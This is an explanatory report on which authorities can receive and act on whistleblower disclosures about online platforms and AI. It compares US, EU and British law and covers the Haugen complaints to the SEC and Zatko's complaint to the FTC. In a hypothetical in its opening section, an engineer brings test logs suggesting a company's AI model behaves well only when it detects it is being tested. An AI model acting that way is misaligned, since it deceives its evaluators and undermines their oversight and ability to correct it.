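# Regulators as recipients of insider disclosures about online platforms and AI

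## What an insider needs from the recipient of a disclosure

An insider disclosure is a report of suspected wrongdoing or danger by someone who learned of it through their work, usually called a whistleblower. The recipient is whoever receives the report, such as a manager, a company's board, a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. Employees of Facebook and Twitter who believed their companies were hiding harms took their evidence to the US securities regulator, the consumer protection agency, members of Congress and the press, because no American regulator was responsible for the safety of online platforms. People who work at AI companies now have some additional options. The European Union's AI Office runs a reporting channel, California protects certain reports to its Attorney General, and several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models.

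The recipient is part of a common academic definition of whistleblowing, which Near and Miceli wrote in 1985. Under that definition, as quoted in *The Sound of Silence*, a paper from Canada's public sector integrity commissioner, members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices "to persons or organizations that may be able to effect action." The choice of recipient also affects legal protection. Some US laws protect a report only if it goes to a particular audience, such as Congress or an inspector general, while others also protect going public, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises the US House of Representatives on whistleblowing. Whether an insider has a legal claim can therefore depend on where they sent the document. The choice also determines whether anyone understands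 the document and acts on it.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of these people made their first report outside their organisation, and over 80% made their last report outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm for having reported (the range reflects cases with incomplete records). Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act each affected the whistleblower in 40–80% of cases. The sample is small and made up of people who became well known, so the percentages are a poor guide to the experience of ordinary employees with a concern. The shift towards outside recipients is better supported, because research without this bias towards well-known people has also found it.

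### Two senses of "competent"

Lawyers call an authority competent when the law has made it responsible for a subject. In *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the European Union's general law on whistleblowers, a "competent authority" is a national authority that the state has designated to receive reports or follow them up. In everyday speech, "competent" describes someone who knows the subject, and a body can be competent in one sense but not the other.

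Suppose a new statute makes a consumer safety office responsible for all dangers from automated systems. The office employs six lawyers and two accountants. An engineer brings in test logs which suggest that her company's AI model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. The office has the power to demand all of the company's documents and to fine the company. But nobody there can tell from the logs whether the model is dangerous or the test was badly written, so the staff ask the company and get no other explanation.

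Suppose the engineer goes instead to a government laboratory whose researchers test such models. They understand the logs within an afternoon and think of several further experiments. But those experiments require access to the unreleased model, which no law obliges the company to give. The law also doesn't name the laboratory as a place to report, so she may have no claim if her employer dismisses her.

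This section calls the first kind of competence authority and the second expertise. A lack of expertise seems easier to fix, since a regulator can hire or borrow engineers, while a laboratory without authority has to wait for a legislature to grant it. But new staff are unlikely to arrive in time to help an insider whose report concerns a model due for release next week. Some recipients are short of both. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes California's Attorney General as needing specialised expertise on catastrophic AI risks and having no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law.

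### Six questions about any recipient

Authority and expertise are each only part of what an insider has to find out. The full set of questions is longer.

1. May an insider report this subject here? Whistleblower statutes generally name the categories of misconduct they cover, and a report outside those categories earns no protection, however serious it is. For AI the important line runs between breaches of law and dangers that break no law. The US Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most employees of the federal executive branch, extends to both. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblowing 101* lists "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" beside violations of law. Many other statutes stop at the violations.

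2. Whom does the law protect, and against what? Employees almost always qualify; contractors, job applicants, volunteers and relatives only sometimes. Dismissal and demotion are the obvious kinds of retaliation, but an employer can also open an investigation into the whistleblower, sue for defamation, or see to it that personal details end up online. US laws generally do not reach these, as the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds points out.

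3. Will the recipient keep the insider's identity secret? Withholding a name may not be enough. If five people attended a meeting and one of them describes it to a regulator, the employer has a short list. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Infosec Guidance* has a phrase for this: for some whistleblowers the "facts are their signature." So the recipient has to be careful with the content of a report as well as with the name on it.

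4. Can the recipient judge technical evidence? This is the question of expertise, and partly one of numbers. Beri and Baker recommend enough staff and money to sort through incoming tips, on the ground that an office attracts future tips by handling the present ones well. A recipient who cannot judge the technical core of a report will probably fall back on whatever can be judged without it, for instance whether a public statement matched an internal memo.

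5. Can the recipient compel documents, access or changes? An insider usually holds a fragment of the record. A body with the power to demand documents can get the rest. Documents may still not settle how an AI model behaves, and then someone needs access to the model itself. The power to order changes is separate again. Members of Congress can investigate, publicise and propose legislation, but a committee cannot order a company to withdraw a product.

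6. Must the recipient reply and follow up? Congressional offices need not work with a whistleblower at all and may be slow to answer, as the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working With Congress* warns. Even where the law is better, many whistleblowers find that investigations move slowly if they take place, according to Transparency International's *Whistleblower protection in 2026* (2026). An insider who hears nothing cannot tell whether to wait or to try somewhere else.

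### The law in the United States, the European Union and Britain

By Transparency International's count, around 150 countries give whistleblowers some legal protection, and roughly 60 have a dedicated and fairly comprehensive law. The answers to the six questions vary widely among these countries.

The United States has no general whistleblower statute for employees of private companies. Congress has protected them through separate laws, each about a particular kind of wrongdoing. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the number at over fifty federal statutes besides the Whistleblower Protection Act. Some are very narrow, such as one in a chart from OSHA (2019), the federal workplace safety agency, for people who report violations of the rules on asbestos in schools. Technology workers have no statute of their own, but they may be able to use the workplace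 safety act or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud where the facts fit.

The statute that applies also determines how long an insider has to file a retaliation claim and how hard the claim is to win. A worker who suffers retaliation for a complaint under the workplace safety act has 30 days to file, and must show that the employer would not have acted but for the complaint. A federal employee under the Whistleblower Protection Act has three years, and needs to show only that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the employer's action.

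State law fills part of the gap, but unevenly. *Selected Anti-Retaliation Provisions for Reporting Wrongdoing in State Whistleblower Statutes* (Hawkins, 2026), a Congressional Research Service memorandum, uses 51 tables to set out the provisions of the states and the District of Columbia. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, an opinion piece in favour of a federal law, write that most states protect only reports of illegality, and they name New York as the exception. California's general statute follows the common pattern. It protects employees who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior, but it does not cover contractors or reports of dangers that break no law. SB 53 has since added a narrow exception for AI. The Institute for Law & AI reads New York's law as protecting reports of significant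 harm to even a single person.

An engineer at an American company who thinks a product is dangerous but not illegal has to find a statute that covers some other aspect of the facts. As a result, evidence about safety goes to a regulator responsible for something else.

The European Union's directive is more general than any US statute, though it too depends on a list. It covers breaches of EU law in ten areas, including financial services, product safety, consumer protection, and privacy and network security, as well as breaches that affect the EU's finances or its internal market. The 2019 list did not include AI as such, but the AI Act of 2024 added breaches of its own rules. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a listed rule also counts as a breach, even if it is not strictly unlawful. Because a directive binds governments and not companies, the insider relies on the national law that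 puts it into effect.

Within that range, the directive protects many people besides current employees, including contractors' staff, the self-employed, shareholders, trainees, former employees and job applicants, as well as colleagues or relatives who might suffer at work because of the insider's report. The insider needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and within the directive's scope, and may report to an authority without first telling the employer. If the insider proves that they made a report and later suffered a detriment, the court presumes that the report caused it, and the employer has to justify what it did.

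The directive also puts duties on the recipient. A competent authority must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. It may reveal the insider's identity only to the staff who handle the report, unless the insider consents or the law requires disclosure for an investigation or a trial. An authority without power over the subject must pass the report to one that has it, and tell the insider. A European who picks the wrong authority may therefore lose some time, whereas an American who does so may lose legal protection. If the authority has taken no appropriate action by the feedback deadline, the insider may go public and keep the law's protection. Insiders may also go public at once with the same protection in some cases, such as an imminent danger to the public. Governments must give authorities adequate resources and train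 staff to handle reports, but the directive does not require those staff to understand the technology in them.

Britain has one general statute, *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (1998), which Parliament inserted into the Employment Rights Act 1996. Northern Ireland has separate rules. A disclosure is protected, meaning that the employer may not punish the worker for making it, if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. These include crimes, breaches of any legal obligation, damage to the environment and the concealment of such things. They also include danger to any individual's health or safety, in Britain or abroad, even if no one has broken a law. The range of subjects the British statute covers therefore suits a worried AI engineer better than that of most American law or of EU law.

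British law restricts who can receive a protected disclosure. Besides the employer and a legal adviser, the main choice is a prescribed person, a body on an official government list for stated subjects. The worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's remit and that the information is substantially true. Protection is harder to get for telling a newspaper, because the worker must not act for personal gain, the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances, and a further condition must apply, such as an earlier report of the same facts to the employer or an "exceptionally serious" failure. If no listed body covers a subject, the worker lacks the simplest protected route to an outside authority.

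Being on the list of prescribed persons obliges a body to do little. The National Audit Office's *The role of prescribed persons* (2015) found that they had no duty to investigate every concern or to give feedback. Ten years later, the government-published study *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain* still included a requirement to investigate among its suggested changes. Most prescribed persons must publish each year how many disclosures they received and how many they decided to act on, according to the government's April 2026 guidance, *Whistleblowing*. Workers have a stronger remedy of their own, since an employment tribunal can award compensation with no upper limit. But volunteers, non-executive directors and most self-employed people probably cannot claim it, according to the government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers*.

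### Confidentiality agreements

An insider has usually signed a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement, which is a promise to keep the company's information secret. The company can sue an employee who breaks it. Many of these agreements contain clauses that, read literally, would forbid reporting to a regulator as well as leaking to a competitor.

Where a whistleblower statute applies, a contract normally cannot stop an insider from making a disclosure, because courts do not enforce a term that a statute overrides. Under the British statute, any term is void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, whether it appears in the original contract or in a settlement that ends a dispute. Under the European Union's directive, no agreement can waive the insider's rights, and an insider who had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure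 necessary to reveal a breach incurs no liability for it, even if the information includes trade secrets. However, the directive does not excuse a crime committed to obtain the information, and it leaves the rules on classified material and legal privilege in place.

The United States has no single rule on whether a contract can waive whistleblower rights. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards* include a ban on such waivers, and cite at least one existing law or precedent as a model for each standard. The standards are recommendations, so an insider has to check whether the relevant statute includes the ban. The securities regulator has its own rule against such agreements.

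A statute overrides the agreement only for the disclosures it protects. An employee who is allowed to give a file to one authority may still breach the contract by showing it to a friend, or to an authority the statute does not cover. If no statute covers the subject, the agreement still binds the employee, as it does in most American states when a danger breaks no law. An unenforceable clause can also deter someone who does not know it is unenforceable, which is presumably why the same American standards call for a statement of whistleblowing rights in every policy that restricts what employees may say. Even an insider who knows the law faces some risk. US protections generally cover only the employment relationship, so a company can still bring a lawsuit it expects to lose, and the insider has to pay for a defence until a court dismisses it.

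## Facebook, 2021: safety evidence filed with a securities regulator

Frances Haugen worked at Facebook as a product manager and data scientist until May 2021. Before she left, she secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, including reports by the company's own researchers on harm to users. Because no federal agency was responsible for overseeing such harm, her lawyers sent the evidence to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. She also took it to journalists and legislators.

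The Wall Street Journal began its series on the documents, the Facebook Files, in September 2021 without naming its source. Whistleblower Aid, the nonprofit that filed her SEC complaints, raised money for legal support while she was still anonymous, through an appeal now titled *Support Frances Haugen, Facebook's Whistleblower*. Haugen identified herself on the CBS programme 60 Minutes on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. She spoke to a committee of the British Parliament on 25 October, to one at the European Parliament on 8 November and to French legislators on 10 November. Meanwhile, CBS News reported, 17 American news organisations reviewed redacted copies of the documents that her lawyers had given to Congress.

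### The complaints

Her lawyers had filed at least eight complaints with the SEC by early October 2021. 60 Minutes obtained copies from a congressional source and published them. In each complaint, the lawyers compared what Facebook had told the public with what its staff had written internally. The table draws on the extracts at CBS News and the summaries at Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

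| Subject | What Facebook had told the public | What the internal documents recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teenagers' health | Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not believe the platform harmed children | 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram said it made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse |
| The 2020 election and the attack on the Capitol | It removed language that incited violence | It acted on as little as 1% of violent speech, and its software recommended conspiracy content to test accounts within two days |
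| Ethnic violence abroad | It was taking the right corrective action after the genocide in Myanmar | It lacked software to detect abuse in Hindi and Bengali, so much of it went unflagged |
| Prominent users | The same rules applied to everyone | A programme called XCheck, or cross-check, exempted many of them, and staff reviewed less than 10% of the content it covered |
| The 2018 change to the news feed | It put friends and family first and improved wellbeing | It made outrage and misinformation more likely to spread |
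| Human trafficking | It had policies and technology to prevent it | Traffickers used the platforms to recruit and exploit victims |
| Number of users | Duplicate accounts were about 5–10% of the total | Use by American teenagers and young adults was shrinking, and some advertising figures counted one person's several accounts as several people |
| Hate speech | It proactively removed over 90% of the hate speech it identified | It removed as little as 3–5% of all hate speech |

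Two more complaints followed in February 2022, on misinformation about climate change and about covid, as The Washington Post reported in *Frances Haugen's lawyers accuse Facebook of misleading investors* (2022).

Members of an alliance against online crime told Whistleblower Network News that they had been filing disclosures about Facebook with the SEC since 2017, before Haugen's lawyers took the same approach. They too argued that Facebook had misled investors about crime and other toxic content on its platforms. Haugen added a large body of evidence from inside the company.

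### From harm to users to harm to investors

A company can sell a product that harms users without breaking securities law, as long as it does not mislead investors about the product. A complaint to the SEC therefore needs a material misstatement, meaning a false or misleading statement that would matter to a reasonable investor's decision. The statement can come from outside a financial report, and Haugen's lawyers relied on testimony to Congress, online posts and media interviews as well as SEC filings.

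The five-page complaint about teenagers compared Facebook's own research on Instagram with what Zuckerberg said in public. In the research, 13.5% of teenage girls said the platform worsened thoughts of suicide and self-injury, and 17% said it worsened eating problems such as anorexia. One line read, "We make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls." Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that he did not believe the platform harmed children. The lawyers argued that he knew of the research when he said this.

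That establishes, at most, that Facebook misled the public. To turn it into a securities complaint, the lawyers had to explain why shareholders would care, and Just Security lists the three reasons they gave. Parents and teenagers who learned the truth might use Instagram less, which would reduce advertising revenue. Some investors would refuse to own the shares on ethical grounds. Others would stay away because they expected stricter regulation. The injury to the girls matters to this argument only because it could cost shareholders money or put them off owning the stock.

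Facebook said that Haugen and the press had misrepresented its research. An Instagram spokesperson told 60 Minutes that on 11 of 12 wellbeing issues, teenage girls who struggled with the issue said Instagram made it better rather than worse. In late September the company also published annotated versions of two sets of research slides. Its reply has some merit, since the figures came from asking teenagers how Instagram affected them, which is weak evidence about what Instagram caused. But it does not refute the finding. If most girls with a problem say the app helps and a minority say it makes them suicidal, the average looks good even though the minority is in danger. A safety regulator would want to know how many girls were in that minority, how badly the app affected them and whether a different design would help, while the SEC needed to know whether Zuckerberg's sentence was misleading.

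The hate speech complaint raises a harder measurement problem. Suppose that users post 1,000 pieces of hate speech and Facebook removes 40, of which its software found 38 before anyone reported them. Facebook has removed 4% of the hate speech, but it can truthfully say that it found 95% of what it removed before users reported it. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, answered 60 Minutes with a third number, a "prevalence" of 0.05%, which is the share of content views that contain hate speech. All three figures can be right at once. Just Security also found the numbers in this complaint difficult to compare, because the executives and the internal researchers had framed them differently. A securities lawyer can judge whether an investor would have taken "over 90%" to mean that most hate speech was gone, but judging whether 4% is negligent or close to the best anyone could do requires knowledge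 of content moderation.

Lawyers disagreed about whether complaints like these could succeed. David Rosenfeld, a former senior SEC enforcement official, said of the complaint about teenagers that "traditionally this is not the kind of thing the SEC would be looking at," according to Fox Business' *Facebook Whistleblower's Claims Test SEC's Reach*. He thought the complaint about user numbers was much closer to the agency's usual work. Marc Fagel, who once ran the SEC's San Francisco office, pointed to a precedent that also began with harm to users. In 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million to settle claims, which it neither admitted nor denied, that it had failed to disclose the misuse of user data by the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. Howard Fischer, a securities lawyer, was more doubtful, titling his article *Facebook whistleblower claims may not amount to securities fraud*. To charge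 the company, the SEC would have to prove that its statements were false or misleading, not just unclear, that it knew this, and that they mattered to investors, as Axios noted in *New complaints unlikely to hobble Facebook* (2021).

### How the SEC's whistleblower programme works

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. The SEC had by then failed to act on repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. An insider starts with Form TCR (for "tip, complaint or referral"), which anyone can submit online or by post. To stay anonymous and still qualify for an award, the insider must file through a lawyer, who signs in the client's place. The SEC does not learn the client's name until it is about to pay the award. For example, *Anonymous Whistleblower's Second Supplemental Submission*, a 2020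 letter about Facebook by Kohn, gives the lawyer's name and address, identifies the client only as a whistleblower, and asks the SEC to keep the document confidential.

SEC staff review the tip and decide whether to investigate. They may pass it to the Justice Department, other agencies or state attorneys general. The agency does not normally confirm that an investigation exists, and it told 60 Minutes this when the programme asked about Haugen. Unlike a European authority, it has no deadline for giving feedback, so an insider may wait for years without learning anything.

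If the tip leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC must pay the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. If an insider's tip had led to the $100 million Cambridge Analytica settlement, the award would have been between $10 million and $30 million. The SEC pays more for important information and for help during the investigation, and may pay more to people who first used their company's internal reporting system. It pays less to those who took part in the misconduct or waited unreasonably long to report it. It reduced eight awards for delay in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

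Few people who send the SEC a tip receive an award. In fiscal year 2025, the agency received about 27,000 tips, including about 12,000 from two individuals. Whistleblowers classified 11% of the tips as "corporate disclosures and financials", the category closest to Haugen's complaints. The SEC paid just over $60 million to 48 people that year and turned down 275 others. The year before, it had paid over $255 million to 47 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The law firm Outten & Golden (2026) links a slowdown in enforcement to a 17% cut in the SEC's staff and to the new administration's priorities.

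Payments have stayed low since. Whistleblower Network News reported in *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* that the SEC refused all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025. By August 2026, total payments for the fiscal year were slightly above the 2025 level, but the average award was the smallest in the programme's history, according to Wang (2026) in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. These figures are weak evidence of how the SEC treats a tip that arrives today, because awards come years after the tips that earned them and a single large case can make up most of a year's total. They are still grounds for thinking that the prospect of an award is a poor reason to choose the SEC as the recipient of a disclosure.

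### What protects someone who reports to the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person's communication with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a non-disclosure agreement for that purpose breaks the rule, and the agreement's wording alone can also break it. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement that could have deterred witnesses in internal investigations, although it knew of no employee the statement had silenced. OpenAI insiders relied on the rule in a 2024 complaint about that company's agreements.

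Two statutes protect whistleblowers from retaliation. The Dodd-Frank Act lets them go straight to federal court and claim double back pay, but the Supreme Court has limited who can use it. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, reported possible securities violations to senior management, and the company fired him. He had not told the SEC or used the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which would have required him to file an administrative complaint within 180 days, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia explains. In February 2018 all nine justices ruled against him. Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation does not extend to someone who has not reported to the SEC, according to SCOTUSblog's summary of the holding in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*.

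Whistleblowers' legal protection therefore depends on whether they contact the SEC before their employer retaliates. An engineer who warns her manager on Monday, loses her job on Tuesday and writes to the SEC on Wednesday has no retaliation claim under Dodd-Frank for the firing. She may still have one under Sarbanes-Oxley, though with a shorter deadline and less money available. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Dodd-Frank Act Whistleblower Protections*, in the National Law Review, notes that Sarbanes-Oxley covers internal reports as well as external ones. A cautious lawyer would tell her to contact the SEC before her manager, or on the same day. That is awkward for companies that want to hear about problems early, and for the SEC, which offers larger awards to people who report internally.

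Insiders have to connect a safety problem to investors for their own legal protection as well as to interest the regulator. Attaullah Baig, a security official at Meta's WhatsApp, lost his job soon after telling Zuckerberg that he had gone to the SEC. In March 2026 a judge dismissed his Sarbanes-Oxley claim, partly because he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of the SEC's rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). The judge left him free to try again.

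The SEC's protections do not cover disclosures to newspapers. One of Haugen's lawyers, Andrew Bakaj, spoke of "lawful, protected disclosures" to the SEC and Congress but did not mention the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that Tech Newsday summarised in *Experts*. Cullen argues in *Like. Share. Repost. Harm?* that Facebook could therefore possibly have sued her over the documents she gave the Journal. It appears not to have done so. A lawsuit would have been a public relations disaster for the company, and that may have protected her better than any statute, though an insider with a less famous story could not count on it.

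### What each recipient did

The SEC was in contact with Haugen's lawyers in the autumn of 2021, according to one of them, John Tye. That December, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the agency and the Justice Department, urging them to open civil and criminal investigations of Facebook (Warren 2021). No SEC enforcement action on Haugen's complaints appears to have become public by December 2026. The SEC may have investigated and quietly closed the case, or it may never have investigated. Federal law generally gives the agency five years to seek a civil penalty, so the deadline has probably passed for most of the statements in the original eight complaints, unless Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, agreed to extend it.

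Press coverage brought a faster result. On 27 September 2021, two weeks after the Journal's first article, Instagram paused its plan for a version of the app for children under 13. This was the clearest product change to follow from the disclosures, and it came before Haugen had publicly identified herself or testified.

Congress held hearings but was slow to legislate. The senators who led the subcommittee introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not pass it before that Congress ended. The House committee on the Capitol attack interviewed Haugen in November 2021 but put none of her information in its final report, according to *2021 Facebook leak*, on Kris Yotam's wiki.

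In Europe, Frances Haugen spoke to legislators who were considering bills drafted before her disclosures. Her evidence gave supporters of strict rules something concrete to cite. The bills became the European Union's Digital Services Act in 2022 and Britain's Online Safety Act in 2023, and both gave regulators powers over the risks that platforms create.

Private plaintiffs have done more than the SEC publicly has with the theory that Facebook misled investors. In November 2021, Ohio's attorney general sued Facebook on behalf of a state pension fund that had owned its shares. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2021) relies on Haugen's documents, and the plaintiffs later expanded it to challenge 60 statements by the company and its executives. In September 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed part of the case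 and let the rest proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the order does not establish that Meta lied, but it is still the best available test of how well Haugen's evidence supports a claim that the company misled investors.

| Subject | Statements challenged | Statements the judge accepted as adequately alleged to be false or misleading |
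| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-check and equal enforcement | 16 | 2 |
| Algorithm and content moderation | 23 | 0 |
| Instagram and young users | 17 | 13 |
| Duplicate accounts | 4 | 0 |

The claims about user numbers, which Rosenfeld had thought closest to the SEC's normal work, failed completely in this lawsuit. They relied on an internal presentation that covered about 5,000 new accounts, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the result applied to Facebook as a whole. The claims about teenage health, which he had thought unusual for the SEC, did best.

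The outcome often depended on the executives' exact wording, not on how badly any child had suffered. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had said that research on teenage girls showed "quite small" effects in both directions. The judge treated this as a statement of fact that the internal research could contradict. The claim over Mosseri's statement that there was little research on children under 13 failed because the plaintiffs had cited only studies of teenagers. The claim over his description of concerns about Facebook's effect on wellbeing as "overblown" also failed, because the studies were about Instagram.

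Many of the other claims failed because the plaintiffs were quoting documents secondhand, from the Journal's articles. The District Court wanted to know who had written each internal report, when, and using what data. One analysis of how Facebook detected hate speech had no date. The SEC was better placed because Haugen's lawyers had given it documents directly and it can demand the rest. For an insider who hopes for legal action, a report's title page and distribution list may be as useful as its most alarming content.

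The law firm Goodwin (2025) reported that the claims about Instagram and about consistent enforcement went forward. Haugen's documents also appeared in lawsuits by families and a school district over harm to young people, according to the news site Context. Those plaintiffs could argue about the harm itself without having to show that it had cost a shareholder money.

### Why the SEC, and what it could not do

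Haugen's choice of the SEC made sense under the law at the time. It was a federal authority that could accept her evidence, provided that her lawyers recast it as evidence that Facebook had misled investors. She could lawfully report to the SEC despite any confidentiality agreement. Protection against dismissal mattered less to her than to most insiders because she had already left, but legal protection for handing over documents was valuable. The SEC also offered secrecy and the chance of an award, though it could pay one only if there was an enforcement action.

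Frances Haugen's lawyers called her "our anonymous client" in their complaints to the SEC, but copies reached 60 Minutes through someone in Congress. She was about to identify herself anyway, but for an insider who wanted to stay anonymous, the SEC's promise of confidentiality would not have covered copies held in a congressional office.

The SEC had considerable power to find out what Facebook knew. An investigation could have forced executives to testify and the company to hand over private communications, as Kang (2021) wrote in *Will the SEC Add to Facebook's Woes?*. The SEC's lawyers could also have understood much of the evidence without outside help, such as the statement that Instagram made body image worse for one girl in three. They would have needed help to judge whether changing Instagram's design would reduce the harm, but that question was outside the SEC's mandate.

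The SEC also could not have ordered such a change. It can seek fines, the return of profits and orders to stop breaking securities law, and it can settle in exchange for better disclosure. These remedies all deal with what a company says. If Facebook had published the findings about teenage girls in its annual report, the complaint would have lost its legal basis, and Instagram could have stayed the same.

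Haugen asked the Senate for a regulator with full access to Facebook's research. Sherry (2021) reports in *Facebook whistleblower asserts company concealed the extent of harm it causes* that she compared existing oversight to a transport department that regulates cars by watching them drive past and has never crash-tested one.

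## Twitter and later Meta disclosures: the FTC, Congress and state attorneys general

Peiter Zatko, a security specialist better known as Mudge, ran security at Twitter from November 2020 until the company fired him in January 2022. Twitter had hired him after teenagers broke into its systems and took over the accounts of Joe Biden and Barack Obama. In July 2022 his lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, which also represented Haugen, sent a complaint about the company's security to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. The press published it in August.

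Zatko told the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2022 that Twitter did not know what data it held or where much of it came from, and that too many employees could access it (Hendrix, 2022, *Transcript*). He said that an internal study by engineers had found that the company knew the purpose and intended use of only about 20% of the data it had collected, and that about half the staff had access to the live system. According to Zatko, when a user harassed members of the board, an employee needed perhaps ten minutes to find the user's home address, phone number, current location and other accounts.

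### An order already in force

Haugen's lawyers had to present evidence of harm to users as evidence of harm to investors. Zatko's lawyers had an easier task at the FTC because an FTC order already required Twitter to protect its users' data.

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence under that ban, but it can settle the case with an order that governs the company's future conduct. If the company breaks the order, the government can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

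Twitter accepted such an order in 2011, after intruders had reached users' private information. The Justice Department's *Opposition to X Corp.’s Motion for Protective Order* (2023) sets out the order's terms. Twitter could not misrepresent how well it protected private data, and it had to maintain a comprehensive security programme and have outside assessors examine it periodically. Zatko said that Twitter had never built the programme. If he was right, that failure alone breached the order, and the FTC would not have to show that investors cared or that Twitter had lied to anyone.

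The government had enforced the order once before. In May 2022, about two months before Zatko's complaint, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented how it would use people's contact details, according to the Justice Department's *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty*. Users had supplied phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, and Twitter had also used them to target advertising. The settlement came with a stricter 20-year order that requires Twitter to assess the risks of each new or modified product before launch, control access to databases of user information, and give the FTC records and testimony on request.

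The new order gives the FTC unusually strong power to demand information. Its staff can send written questions and demands for documents without going to a judge, and the company has 14 days to answer under penalty of perjury. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), a request from Twitter's successor to end the order, calls this "a standing subpoena power", which is a hostile but fairly accurate description.

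Zatko had left before the 2022 order took effect, so what he saw himself could only be evidence of a breach of the 2011 order. The FTC could find out by asking whether the weaknesses he described were still there. If they were, they would also breach the 2022 order.

The FTC offers insiders less than the SEC does. It pays no whistleblower awards, and the FTC Act does not forbid employers to punish someone for reporting to the agency. State law may forbid it, depending on where the employee works, and California's general whistleblower statute probably does. The SEC's protection did not cover Zatko's dismissal, because he filed his complaint about six months after it. His main legal risk came from his severance agreement, under which Twitter paid him about $7 million in June 2022 and he promised to keep quiet. The Wall Street Journal reported that the agreement allowed government whistleblower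 complaints and testimony to Congress.

### Twitter's reply

Twitter said that it had fired Zatko for poor performance and that his account was false. It responded to his claims about the FTC order by citing the outside audits it had filed with the agency, and said that Zatko had taken no part in them and did not fully understand the company's obligations, according to KTVZ's *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?*. Zatko said in his disclosure that members of his staff who knew the FTC work closely had told him Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order and was not on course to. After the Senate hearing, a company spokesperson called the allegations "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies", but Twitter did not say which allegations were incorrect, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

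Twitter had a point about Zatko's secondhand knowledge. At the hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him whether he had ever been in a call or meeting with the FTC where he heard Twitter make specific misrepresentations. Carpenter (2022), in *Why Twitter executives shouldn’t sweat a whistleblower’s Senate testimony too much*, thought that Zatko had produced no clear proof that the company deliberately misled regulators. Such proof would have mattered a great deal in a fraud case, but it mattered less in determining whether Twitter had maintained the security programme it was required to have. The FTC could also question the staff Zatko was relying on.

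The audits are evidence in Twitter's favour, but they are harder to weigh. Zatko complained to the senators that regulators let technology companies "grade their own homework". An assessor whom the company chooses and pays, and who depends on it for information, can miss a lot. To address this, the 2022 order required assessors not to rely mainly on management's assurances.

### What the agencies did

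The FTC opened a new inquiry after Zatko's complaint, as Bloomberg News' *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024) reported. The agency widened the inquiry after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and half the workforce left within weeks.

The agency used its powers under the order to take sworn testimony from five former employees. Lea Kissner, the former chief information security officer, said that about half of the controls in the security programme no longer had anyone responsible for them. Damien Kieran, the former chief privacy officer, put the figure for privacy controls at about 37%. Ernst & Young, which was supposed to assess the programme, resigned in February 2023 after its main contact at the company changed six times in two months.

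One incident suggests that the order affected conduct inside the company. In December 2022 Musk told staff to give a journalist full access to Twitter's systems. Security employees feared that this would expose private user data and break the order, so they had colleagues look things up for the journalist instead. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, told House Republicans in February 2024 that employees had prevented a violation. Unlike a complaint on file at an agency, the order gave those employees a legal reason to resist their new owner.

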